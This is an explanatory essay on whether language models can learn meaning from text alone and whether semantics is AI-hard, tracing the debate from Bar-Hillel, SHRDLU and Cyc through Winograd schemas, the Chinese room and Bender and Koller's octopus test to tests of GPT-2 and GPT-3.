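# Can Language Models Learn Meaning from Text Alone, and Is Semantics AI-Hard?

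## What the question asks: text-only training, kinds of meaning and AI-hard problems

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to strings of text. Developers train it on a large collection of writing, and in the purest case it gets no pictures, sounds or contact with the things the writing is about. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model can learn what words mean. An older dispute is about how much intelligence it takes to understand language fully. Some researchers call this problem AI-hard, meaning that a machine could solve it only if it matched people across the whole range of intellectual work.

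Both disputes are harder than they need to be because people use "meaning" for several different things and "language model" for systems trained in very different ways.

### Next-token prediction

To train a language model on the sentence "She filled the kettle to make tea", software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She filled the kettle to make", it might give "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.3 and "gravel" almost nothing. The next token in the text is "tea", so the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "tea", and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that penalty. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, and would be about 4.6 for 0.01. Training by next-token prediction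 repeats this step over a whole corpus, which for a large model now means trillions of tokens.

The penalty depends only on form, the observable side of language, which consists of characters or tokens and their order. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) compares the task to the cloze test, in which students fill in a word missing from a passage. The psychologist Wilson Taylor introduced the test in 1953. The comparison is only partly apt, because a student already has years of experience with kettles when filling in the blank, whereas a model starts from random numbers.

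The main reason to expect a model to learn meaning from text alone is the distributional hypothesis, an idea from mid-century linguistics associated with Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. It holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose that in a small corpus "coffee" appears near "cup" eight times, near "drink" six times and near "engine" never. For "tea" the counts are seven, seven and zero, and for "diesel" they are zero, one and nine. Each word's counts form a list of three numbers that gives a direction in space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. The cosine is 0.99 for "coffee" and "tea" and 0.07 for "coffee" and "diesel", although nobody told the computer that tea and coffee are drinks. Modern models learn much longer lists of numbers instead of counting neighbours, but they also place words with similar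 uses near one another, and Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, describe them as continuing Harris's tradition.

The hypothesis is about similarity, and similarity isn't all there is to meaning. "Hot" and "cold" turn up in much the same sentences.

### Inferential, referential and intended meaning

Consider "The soup is getting cold."

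Part of a competent speaker's understanding is knowing how the sentence relates to other sentences. It contradicts "The soup is warming up." It entails "The soup is losing heat", which means that if the first sentence is true, the second must be true as well. It suggests, without entailing, that somebody has left the soup uneaten. Inferential semantics consists of such relations among expressions, including synonymy, contradiction and entailment. Recognizing them can require factual knowledge. As Søgaard points out, a speaker has to know that cars are vehicles to see that buying a car implies buying a vehicle.

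Referential semantics is the part of meaning that links expressions to things and events in the world. "Soup" applies to a certain kind of food, and on a given occasion "the soup" refers to the contents of a particular bowl. Some meaningful words, such as "if", have no referent, but for many words this link is what people have in mind when they ask whether a machine knows what it is talking about.

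An utterance's intended meaning is what the speaker wants to convey by it on that occasion. A father who calls the sentence up the stairs means that the children should come down and eat. A customer who says it to a waiter is probably complaining. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that a workmate should bring one. Extralinguistic context often determines the intended meaning in such cases. This is the part of the situation that is not language, such as where the speakers are and what they can see.

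A system could have the inferential part of meaning and lack the rest. A program might correctly answer every question about what follows from "The soup is getting cold" and what conflicts with it, yet be unable to tell the soup from the tablecloth through a restaurant camera. Given only the sentence, with no hint of who said it or where, the program also could not tell whether the speaker was calling someone to eat or complaining. A human reader would do no better, so this last limit is not specific to machines. Text can also supply some of the missing context. In a novel, the line before the utterance may well mention that the speaker is calling up the stairs.

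Some writers reserve "semantics" for reference and call everything a text-only model learns syntax, by which they mean patterns in how forms are arranged. Søgaard suspects that many of them agree in substance with those who say the models learn only inferential semantics. That seems right, at least for those who accept that the models draw good inferences and object only to calling this semantics.

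Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they stand for. The standard illustration is a person looking up words in a dictionary written entirely in a language they don't know. Every definition leads to more unknown words, and the search never reaches an object. Researchers disagree about what provides grounding. Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, thought it required senses and the ability to act on things, while others think a causal history or the right internal structure can be enough. The octopus argument, a well-known thought experiment about a listener who hears only the words, applies the same worry about grounding to language models.

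When a model processes a sentence, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier used to test whether these activations contain a particular fact, such as whether the soup in a story is hot or cold at a given moment. Researchers collect activations from many stories, label each with the right answer, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on stories it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple program can read. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's output changes.

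### AI-hard and AI-complete

The engineer Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the mathematical study of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be efficiently converted into it, so that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for them all. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP.

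A problem is AI-hard, by analogy with NP-hard, if it is at least as hard as building general intelligence, a system that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Strictly, an AI-hard problem is AI-complete only if general intelligence would also be enough to solve it, but most writers use the two terms interchangeably, and both are informal. Complexity theorists can prove that a problem is NP-hard because they have exact definitions of the class NP and of what counts as converting one problem into another. General intelligence has no agreed definition of that kind, so calling a problem AI-hard usually expresses a belief. Roman Yampolskiy and others have proposed stricter tests.

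People who call semantics AI-hard usually mean comprehensive semantics, the ability to recover the meaning of any ordinary text in any context, including meaning that depends on knowledge of the world. The sentence "The pharmacist sent him away because the prescription bore the date 30 February" has simple grammar, but to see why the pharmacist did it, a reader needs to know something about calendars, forged or careless paperwork, and pharmacists. The claim that semantics is AI-hard rests on there being no limit to what other sentences might require, not on this one sentence requiring general intelligence.

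### What current systems learn from

Training on text prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The first question is about base models.

Developers then usually add feedback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two broad steps in training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, it generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the kinds of responses that score well. A program can do the grading instead when it can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Feedback matters to the debate about meaning because, as Cheng and Cotterell observe, human ratings carry information about successful communication that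 raw text lacks. A reviewer may have checked an answer against the world before marking it wrong.

Other developers train on images together with text. In *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*, the journalist Cheng uses "native multimodality" to mean training one model on different kinds of data together, rather than attaching a separate image reader to a text model later. A captioned photograph of a heron gives the model a pattern of pixels to go with the word, which text alone can't quite do.

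The leading systems of late 2026 are trained on text, images and feedback. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same ranges for text and images, reports no audio or video, and mentions preference data for reinforcement learning. The newer Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all accept images and went through what Anthropic (2026) calls "substantial post-training".

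Large text-only models still exist, mostly from Chinese developers. Cheng reported in August 2026 that the latest general models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent were still primarily text-based, while Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance had committed to training with images. NVIDIA lists text as the only kind of training data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, again more than 10 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek also post-trains its V4 models on question-and-answer pairs that its researchers construct by hand or automatically. The text-only group is also shrinking. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was a pure text model and that its successor K2.5, from January 2026, has vision. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has an experimental multimodal version of V4 Flash.

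All of this depends on what companies choose to disclose, which isn't much. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* project grades the training-data summaries required by EU law. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4's a D+ for both.

So the best-known systems are poor evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. If GPT-6 Astra describes a sunset accurately, it may have learned to do so from images. Its failures are also hard to interpret, because a model trained without images might succeed where one trained with them fails. Cheng cites an experiment by Kimi K2.5's developers in which adding visual data midway through training at first made the model worse at text. The cleanest evidence comes from base models trained only on text, including older systems and small models that researchers train themselves to control the training data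 exactly. The next best evidence comes from text-only models that also had feedback training, though the feedback may have taught the ability in question rather than merely brought it out.

Text-only corpora are less straightforward than they used to be, because they can now include descriptions written by vision-language models. Anthropic, for example, names such models among the sources of synthetic data for Opus 5. A model trained on these descriptions still seems to count as text-only, since it receives only text, and the rest of the corpus was also written by people who had seen the world.

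None of these restrictions apply to the question of AI-hardness. A system that mastered comprehensive semantics without being generally intelligent would count against the claim that semantics is AI-hard, regardless of what it learned from.

### How the two answers combine

Whether language models can learn meaning from text alone may depend on whether the meaning is inferential, referential or intended. The most demanding version of the question is whether a text-only model could acquire comprehensive semantics, and this version is useful for comparison with the question of whether semantics is AI-hard. A yes or no to either question is compatible with a yes or no to the other.

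| | Comprehensive semantics is AI-hard | Comprehensive semantics is not AI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Text alone can teach it** | A text-only model that fully understood language would be a general intelligence. | A model could learn from text to understand whatever people write, and still be unable to run a long project or do original science. |
| **Text alone cannot teach it** | A machine would need some other source of information and general intelligence as well. | A machine would need some other source of information, perhaps a camera or a conversation partner, but a fairly narrow system could make use of it. |

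Two remarks that Cheng quotes show that people can take a side on the first question while leaving open whether full understanding requires general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called text "a projection of the world", which suggests that a model could recover much of the world from it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has replied in effect that most human knowledge never gets into text.

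People sometimes argue from one question to the other, but this requires an extra premise. For instance, someone who believes that general intelligence requires a body cannot accept the top left cell of the table, but that conclusion depends on the belief about bodies, which needs its own defence. A gap in what text can teach also doesn't show that filling it takes general intelligence. A text-only model cannot find out whether a particular bowl of soup is cold, but adding a thermometer would fix that.

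## Why understanding language was thought to require general intelligence

For roughly the first forty years of work on computers and language, most researchers tried to write meaning down by hand. They typed in dictionaries and grammars, and when those weren't enough they typed in facts about the world, but there were always more facts to add. Many concluded that a machine could understand language only if it knew roughly everything that people know and could reason about it. The idea that semantics is AI-hard grew out of this experience.

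### The box in the pen

Translation was the first language task that researchers tried to automate. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Terry Winograd (1974) describes the original plan as looking up each word in a dictionary and rearranging the results to fit the other language's grammar. The plan fails on pairs like "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river". The sentences have the same grammar, but Japanese marks a buyer and a location differently, so a translator must know that rivers don't buy fish to choose the right marking.

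The best-known argument that this problem was fatal comes from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. Readers rely on knowing that a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, which no dictionary of the time recorded.

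One reply was to let the machine look at more of the text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if you can see enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to the page, but that a computer holding a whole book in memory would still lack that knowledge. He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that chooses the writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets the first sentence right but not the second, where "pen" means an enclosure.

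Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because there is no limit to the facts that people know. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People work out such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances. The machine would therefore need both a vast encyclopedia and a way to identify which consequences of its facts mattered for a given sentence.

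Bar-Hillel's practical conclusion was more modest than his claim about imaginable programs. He ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation "for the foreseeable future" and wanted human editors to correct the machine's output. He admitted that he did not know how often sentences like his example occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) was quite certain that machine translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even on scientific material. Anthony Oettinger (1963), another translation researcher, agreed with the main outlines of the critique. In 1966, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the research had failed.

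### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program Winograd wrote as a doctoral project at MIT. The idea behind it was that a machine that can't know everything might still know everything about something very small. SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot arm above a table with coloured blocks, some pyramids and a box. A person typed ordinary English, and the program moved the objects on a screen and typed replies. It had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds per sentence.

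At one point in Winograd's sample conversation, the arm is holding a red block, and the user tells SHRDLU to look for a taller block than "the one you are holding" and then to "put it into the box." SHRDLU has to work out what three phrases refer to. It takes "one" to mean "block" and checks its record of the scene to find that it is holding the red block. It searches the scene for a taller block and finds a blue one. The word "it" could refer to either block, so SHRDLU uses rules of thumb to choose the taller one and prints this assumption for the user.

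SHRDLU has now turned the command into the goal of getting the blue block into the box. It has procedures for reaching such goals, and each procedure can call others. Putting a block somewhere requires grasping it, and grasping it requires an empty hand, so the arm sets down the red block, picks up the blue one and drops it in the box.

SHRDLU's knowledge of the scene also helped it parse ambiguous sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. The user might want the pyramid that is already on the block to go into the box, or the pyramid to go onto the block that is already in the box. As it parsed the sentence, the program checked the scene, found that only the second reading made sense, and acted on it. This is the same kind of choice as the one between the two pens, and SHRDLU could make it because Winograd had written down all the relevant facts about its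 world.

A user could teach SHRDLU that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program would then build one. But Winograd pointed out that a user could not teach it the word "face", as in the face of a block. A face is part of an object without being an object, and the program had no such concept. Adding it might have required changing every procedure that dealt with parts.

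Yorick Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, praised SHRDLU but doubted that anyone could extend it to ordinary language. It defined "pick up" as a procedure in which the arm grasps an object and rises, which covers only one case and doesn't help with "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train." SHRDLU also relied on strict deduction. Wilks contrasted this with the sentence "the soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". Readers take "several" to mean the women, because people who get shot tend to fall. The meaning is clear even though people who get shot don't always fall and the soldiers might have tripped, so a program that reasons only from what must be true can't work it out.

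By then Winograd had already stopped work on SHRDLU and started on a system based on different principles. According to notes on a 1998 lecture by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, researchers had hoped to reach human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds of this kind. But combining a program for blocks with one for railway stations doesn't produce a program that understands someone picking up a bag of toy blocks on a platform. Winograd had already recognized the scale of the problem in his thesis, which ends by calling the challenge of programming a computer to use language "really the challenge of producing intelligence."

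### What Montague's semantics computes

Around the same time, the logician Richard Montague showed how to compute the meanings of a range of English sentences with mathematical precision while leaving out most knowledge of the world. His work belongs to the tradition that *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022) calls denotational semantics. In this tradition, the meaning of an expression is the set of objects or situations it describes.

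Imagine a kitchen that contains a copper kettle, a steel kettle and a teapot. In this situation the word "kettle" stands for a set with two members, and "empty" stands for the set of empty things. The word "every" expresses a relation between two sets:

"Every A is B" is true if and only if A ⊆ B, meaning that each member of A is also a member of B.

If the copper kettle and the teapot are empty but the steel kettle is full, "Every kettle is empty" is false, because the steel kettle is in the set of kettles but not in the set of empty things. Montague gave rules of this kind for each way of combining words, so that the meanings of the parts and the grammar together determine the meaning of the whole. The meaning of a whole sentence is its truth conditions, a rule that assigns true or false to every possible situation.

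This is enough to compute some entailments. Copper kettles are a subset of kettles, so any situation that makes "Every kettle is empty" true also makes "Every copper kettle is empty" true. The same inference works with a nonsense noun in place of "kettle", so it doesn't require knowing what a kettle is for.

But the theory takes the sets themselves as given. It doesn't explain how to recognize a kettle, and it doesn't include the fact that an empty kettle can't be used to make tea. A logician can add facts about particular words as extra axioms, known as meaning postulates, but has to think of each one and write it down. For "The box was in the pen", the theory gives exact truth conditions for both the playpen and the writing pen, but no way to select the meaning the writer intended. This doesn't count against Montague's own goal, which was to show that English could have the kind of semantics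 that logicians give to formal languages. In the terms used earlier, he explained the part of inferential semantics that depends on grammar and on words like "every" and "not", but Bar-Hillel's problem lies in the rest of inferential semantics.

### Schank's scripts

Roger Schank and his students started from the knowledge instead. One of their early programs, MARGIE, took in short sentences and drew conclusions that a person might draw. In Winograd's account, when told that John gave Mary some aspirin, it could answer that Mary was sick. That is a sensible guess, but it could be wrong, since John may have given her the aspirin only to carry.

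MARGIE worked with single sentences. To handle stories, Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced scripts, which describe familiar sequences of events. A restaurant script has roles for a customer, a waiter and a cook, and a standard sequence in which the customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Suppose a story reads, "Ines went to a restaurant. She ordered soup, left a large tip and walked home." A program with the script assigns Ines the role of the customer and fills in the events that the writer skipped. It can then answer that a waiter brought the soup and that Ines ate it, although neither fact is in the text. SAM, a program that Manning lists among the notable hand-built systems of the period, read simple stories this way.

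Scripts work because writers leave out what everyone expects. They are much less useful when something unexpected happens, which is often why people tell a story at all. If the waiter faints, the program needs knowledge about fainting and about what customers do when someone collapses. If Ines is in the restaurant to inspect the kitchen, she may never order anything, and the program has to detect that the usual script doesn't apply. Someone could add a script for health inspections, but then the program would have to choose between scripts or combine them, which again depends on general knowledge. The relative sizes of toy boxes and pens aren't part of any sequence of events, so they would have to be stored elsewhere.

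### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the most determined attempt to write down common sense as statements in formal logic. Lenat (1995) gives some examples. Nobody eats while asleep. People's noses are usually visible, but their hearts aren't. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

The rule about eating might become "for every person and every time, if the person is eating at that time, the person is awake at that time". If Omar ate at noon, a program can then deduce that he was awake at noon. But some sleepwalkers eat, so the rule needs an exception, as do most other common-sense rules.

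Lenat thought that such facts were unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. If he was right, a text-only model would have trouble learning them from direct statements, but it might still infer them from other text. For example, hardly anyone writes that people have to be awake to eat, but the many descriptions of people waking up and then having breakfast provide indirect evidence for it.

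Lenat didn't intend to enter everything by hand. He predicted that once Cyc had enough common sense, it would begin to learn by reading texts and running its own experiments (Liu, 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules. The obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* reports that he and his collaborators eventually wrote more than 25 million, and that he had known the work might take decades or even centuries. According to Liu, Cyc ended up with about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce. The breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and Liu concludes that, after forty years, Cyc has failed.

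Cyc failed at its main goal, though Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic all turned to it for help with practical problems. People disagree about what went wrong. Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for something beyond logic alone. Gary Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that machines still have to represent common sense and reason about it, whether or not Cyc was the way to do it. Near the end of his life, Lenat argued for connecting a system like Cyc to large language models to make the models more trustworthy.

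### The term "AI-complete"

By the mid-1980s, researchers on vision, planning and language had all met a version of this problem. Erik Mueller used the term "AI-complete" for it in his 1987 doctoral thesis at UCLA on a computer model of daydreaming. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, meaning that a solution to any one problem in artificial intelligence would bring solutions to all the others. In a 1988 conference paper, John Mallery credited the term to Fanya Montalvo. The term entered the Jargon File, Eric Raymond's dictionary of programmers' slang, in 1991, and Stuart Shapiro gave "AI-Complete Tasks" a section of an article in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* in 1992. Natural language understanding and computer vision became standard examples.

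Mueller's claim that the hard problems of AI are in effect one problem is much stronger than Bar-Hillel's claim that translation needs wide knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Complexity theorists support claims like Mueller's by showing explicitly how to convert one problem into another, but nobody did this for daydreaming.

For language, the conversion might work by turning a question on any subject into a question about a text, since people can write about anything. A machine that could answer every question about every text would then have to be able to reason about every subject. The weak point is that understanding a question doesn't require being able to answer it. Someone can understand the sentence "The committee asked whether the bridge would survive a stronger earthquake" without knowing whether it would. So the argument depends on how much reasoning counts as part of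 understanding, and the later formal accounts of AI-hardness have to specify that before they can prove anything about semantics.

### Winograd schemas

If understanding needs knowledge of the world, it should be possible to test for that knowledge, but conversation is a poor test. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what people typed. If someone typed "I am very lonely," it replied, "How long have you been very lonely?" Winograd observed that people can be quite convinced that such a program understands them, because they make the connections themselves.

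In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that leaves much less room for this. He took the idea from a pair of sentences in Winograd's work on SHRDLU:

- The city councilmen refused to give the women a permit for a demonstration because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused to give the women a permit for a demonstration because they advocated revolution.

In the first sentence "they" means the councilmen, and in the second it means the women. Winograd noted that a translator into French has to decide which group is meant, because French uses "ils" for a group of men and "elles" for a group of women. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas. A computer reads one of the sentences and has to say which group "they" refers to.

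The two sentences differ only in their last two words, but the change reverses the answer, so simple grammatical rules fail. A program that always picks the subject, or always picks the nearest noun, gets exactly one of the two right, which is no better than chance. Bar-Hillel's pen and inkstand example worked in much the same way, with word order making the difference.

Levesque and his colleagues also wanted to exclude simpler kinds of word knowledge. They rejected a pair of sentences in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant in one and carcinogenic in the other. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program needs only a rough list of which adjectives go with which kinds of thing. Such a list doesn't help with Winograd's example, because both the councilmen and the women could fear violence or advocate revolution. The designers also tried to avoid pairs that a program could solve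 by checking which words often occur together. The remaining pairs should require knowledge of why people do things. Winograd explained his example by saying that councilmen usually favour law and order and are unlikely to be revolutionaries.

Solving one schema doesn't require general intelligence, because a programmer could add a rule about councilmen and permits. Bar-Hillel had already remarked that such a rule would be useless for the next example. The test therefore needs a large collection of schemas that the programmer hasn't seen. Language models later got nearly all of the original schemas right, which started an argument about whether the test's design had excluded shortcuts.

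### What the failure of hand-coding leaves open

Decades of hand-coding are good evidence that ordinary sentences depend on a huge amount of unstated knowledge, and that much of it has exceptions and interacts with the rest in ways no one can list in advance. They are much weaker evidence about what a machine would need to acquire this knowledge. Bar-Hillel considered only one way of getting it into a computer, which was having people enter it. SHRDLU, SAM and Cyc also depended mainly on this method.

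Some critics were careful not to dismiss every approach to AI. In the later paper *Thinking machines*, Winograd found more truth in the criticisms of AI than in the enthusiastic predictions, but he blamed the philosophy behind the research and limited his verdict to AI "as now conceived". In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus again argued that hand-written rules had failed, and described neural networks as the new approach that some researchers had been hoping for.

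From about 1993, as Manning recounts, large collections of digital text became available and researchers turned to programs that learned from them. At first the programs mostly counted things, such as what kinds of noun follow the verb "capture", and learned little about meaning. Neural networks trained on prediction did far better from 2018 onwards. Google Translate shows how far learning from text could go on Bar-Hillel's own problem, machine translation, without anyone entering facts such as the sizes of pens by hand. It launched in 2006 with statistical models built from translated documents, and since 2020 it has used a single neural network trained on all its languages at once. Manning calls the quality of automatic translation "remarkable", though the system still makes mistakes.

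Google's network could translate without being able to plan a journey or prove a theorem, so very good translation, at least, doesn't seem to require general intelligence. Large language models also translate well, but their success is less informative on this point because they can do so many other things.

Translation is also easier than comprehensive semantics, because a translator can often preserve an ambiguity without resolving it. Finnish uses the same pronoun, "he", for any group of people, so a program can translate the sentences about the councilmen into Finnish without working out who feared violence.

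## The case that text alone cannot teach meaning

Learning from text spared researchers the work of entering facts by hand. But some philosophers and linguists argue that a machine can't learn meaning this way, however much text it processes, because text is only form, and meaning connects form to something else. Two versions of the argument are decades older than today's language models.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

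In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person finds the shapes in the books, copies out the shapes the rules call for, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, yet the person doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, because it also only follows rules about the shapes of symbols.

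A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the books, leave the room and still understand nothing. This convinces people who already believe that manipulating symbols by their shapes (syntax) can never be enough for meaning (semantics). But the argument assumes that belief as a premise, and the story only makes it feel plausible. It's hard to know how far to trust that feeling, since nobody can really picture a person carrying out the billions of steps that a good reply in Chinese might take.

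Harnad's dictionary argument is about learning a language rather than running a program. An English speaker with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary might eventually decipher it by drawing on their first language and general knowledge, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would have no way to start. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic program was in this second position, and a text-only model seems to be too.

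His remedy, though, requires only some words to be connected directly to the senses. A person who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives "red" as an example of a word that needs the connection. Students asked for its meaning tend to reply that red is a colour, or mention wavelengths, but small children can pick out red things without knowing any of that. They learn the word from experience with things that other people call red.

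### Meaning as a relation to intentions

The best-known argument aimed at language models comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They start from a definition. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which contains the pair (e, i) whenever speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand e is to recover i from it. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, though this can also be something abstract, like a bank account or an imaginary world.

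A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same across uses. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener recovers the words' conventional meaning, which involves a French emperor, and then uses the situation to infer that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

A text corpus contains members of E but none of I or S, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on it does not get enough information to learn either relation.

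Suppose a language has two words, "ba" and "du", and one means rain and the other sun. A complete record of everyone's messages shows a learner how often each word occurs and in what order, but the learner can't tell from this alone which word means rain. It could guess if it started by assuming, for instance, that sun is more common than rain and that people mention each about as often as it occurs. So the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning is strongest for a learner with no such assumptions.

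### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate their view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that can't see either island, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict accurately how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts replying to A as if it were B.

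When A sends small talk about daily life, O may well fool A, because replies to such messages mostly serve a social purpose and only have to be coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build one. It may have noticed that these words occur in contexts like those of "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that reply. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this is because A alone gives the reply its meaning.

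Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer requires connecting words to real sticks and real bears, and some invention. Bender and Koller think O would fail here, and that A would notice the deception if A survived.

### Two claims about the octopus

Bender and Koller claim that O has not learned meaning, even when its replies are good, and that its replies will eventually reveal this. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay from the debate that followed, points out that Searle makes only the first claim. His room gives perfect answers by stipulation, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained on form alone will fail a sensitive enough test.

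The claim about meaning follows from Bender and Koller's definition and from what O had access to, so no test of O's behaviour bears on it. Bender has called it a "category error" to credit a system that has seen only form with understanding meaning. If someone asks a text-only model what the father calling about the soup wants, it may answer that he wants the children to come and eat. On Bender and Koller's definition, the model has only matched one expression with another. People who think that describing an intent correctly is a way of recovering it will disagree, and more correct answers won't settle the disagreement.

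The claim about behaviour, that some test will expose O, is testable but hard to refute. It doesn't specify which test, so O could pass a thousand and the claim might still be true. Bender even wrote that the point was what O's input lacked, not whether O could fool A. But the paper also contains predictions about particular tasks, and those can turn out wrong.

The amount of text also matters differently for the two claims. Bender and Koller say that it makes no difference how long O listens, which is correct if the question is whether O has access to anything besides form. But O's behaviour surely depends on how much it has heard. An octopus that has listened only to two islanders knows little about bears, while a model trained on the web has processed the writing of hunters, park rangers and biologists. Bender and Koller answer that people keep forming new intentions, so O would have to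 memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But memorizing isn't the only option, since a child who has learned to add can do sums that nobody has set before.

### How the bear prompt has aged

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tried the bear scenario on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had learned only by predicting text. They wrote a prompt in which a character called Robinson cries for help and a survivalist begins to answer, and had GPT-2 continue it five times. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was that Robinson should place the sticks over his head so that his heart stops and he feels no fear. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", which it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning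 any model trained only to predict strings.

*To Dissect an Octopus* objects that GPT-2's task in these prompts was to produce a likely continuation of some web text, which might be a joke or a story, rather than to give good advice or correct sums. The essay compares this with an experiment on BERT, Google's model for filling in blanks, whose top guesses for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". People seldom write down obvious truths, so a model may have the relevant information and still produce false sentences.

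GPT-3 arrived a few months later. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the prompts through it, and that it got the arithmetic right and gave reasonable advice about the bear after he adjusted the prompt somewhat. GPT-3 was still a pure language model then. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-3 as not grounded in video, physical interaction or human feedback. The prediction that no such model could add three and five was therefore wrong within the year. It was also a poor prediction, because a model could get that sum right just by having seen it often.

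The bear result is less clear. As the essay notes, GPT-3 may have been roughly recalling published wildlife advice, and the episode was meant to test whether B could handle something new. A companion who can help only after someone has carefully reworded the question would also be of little use to A. On the other hand, Bender and Koller never said what a good answer would be. The usual North American advice is to fight back if a black bear attacks and to play dead if a grizzly does, so using sticks is sometimes the wrong response.

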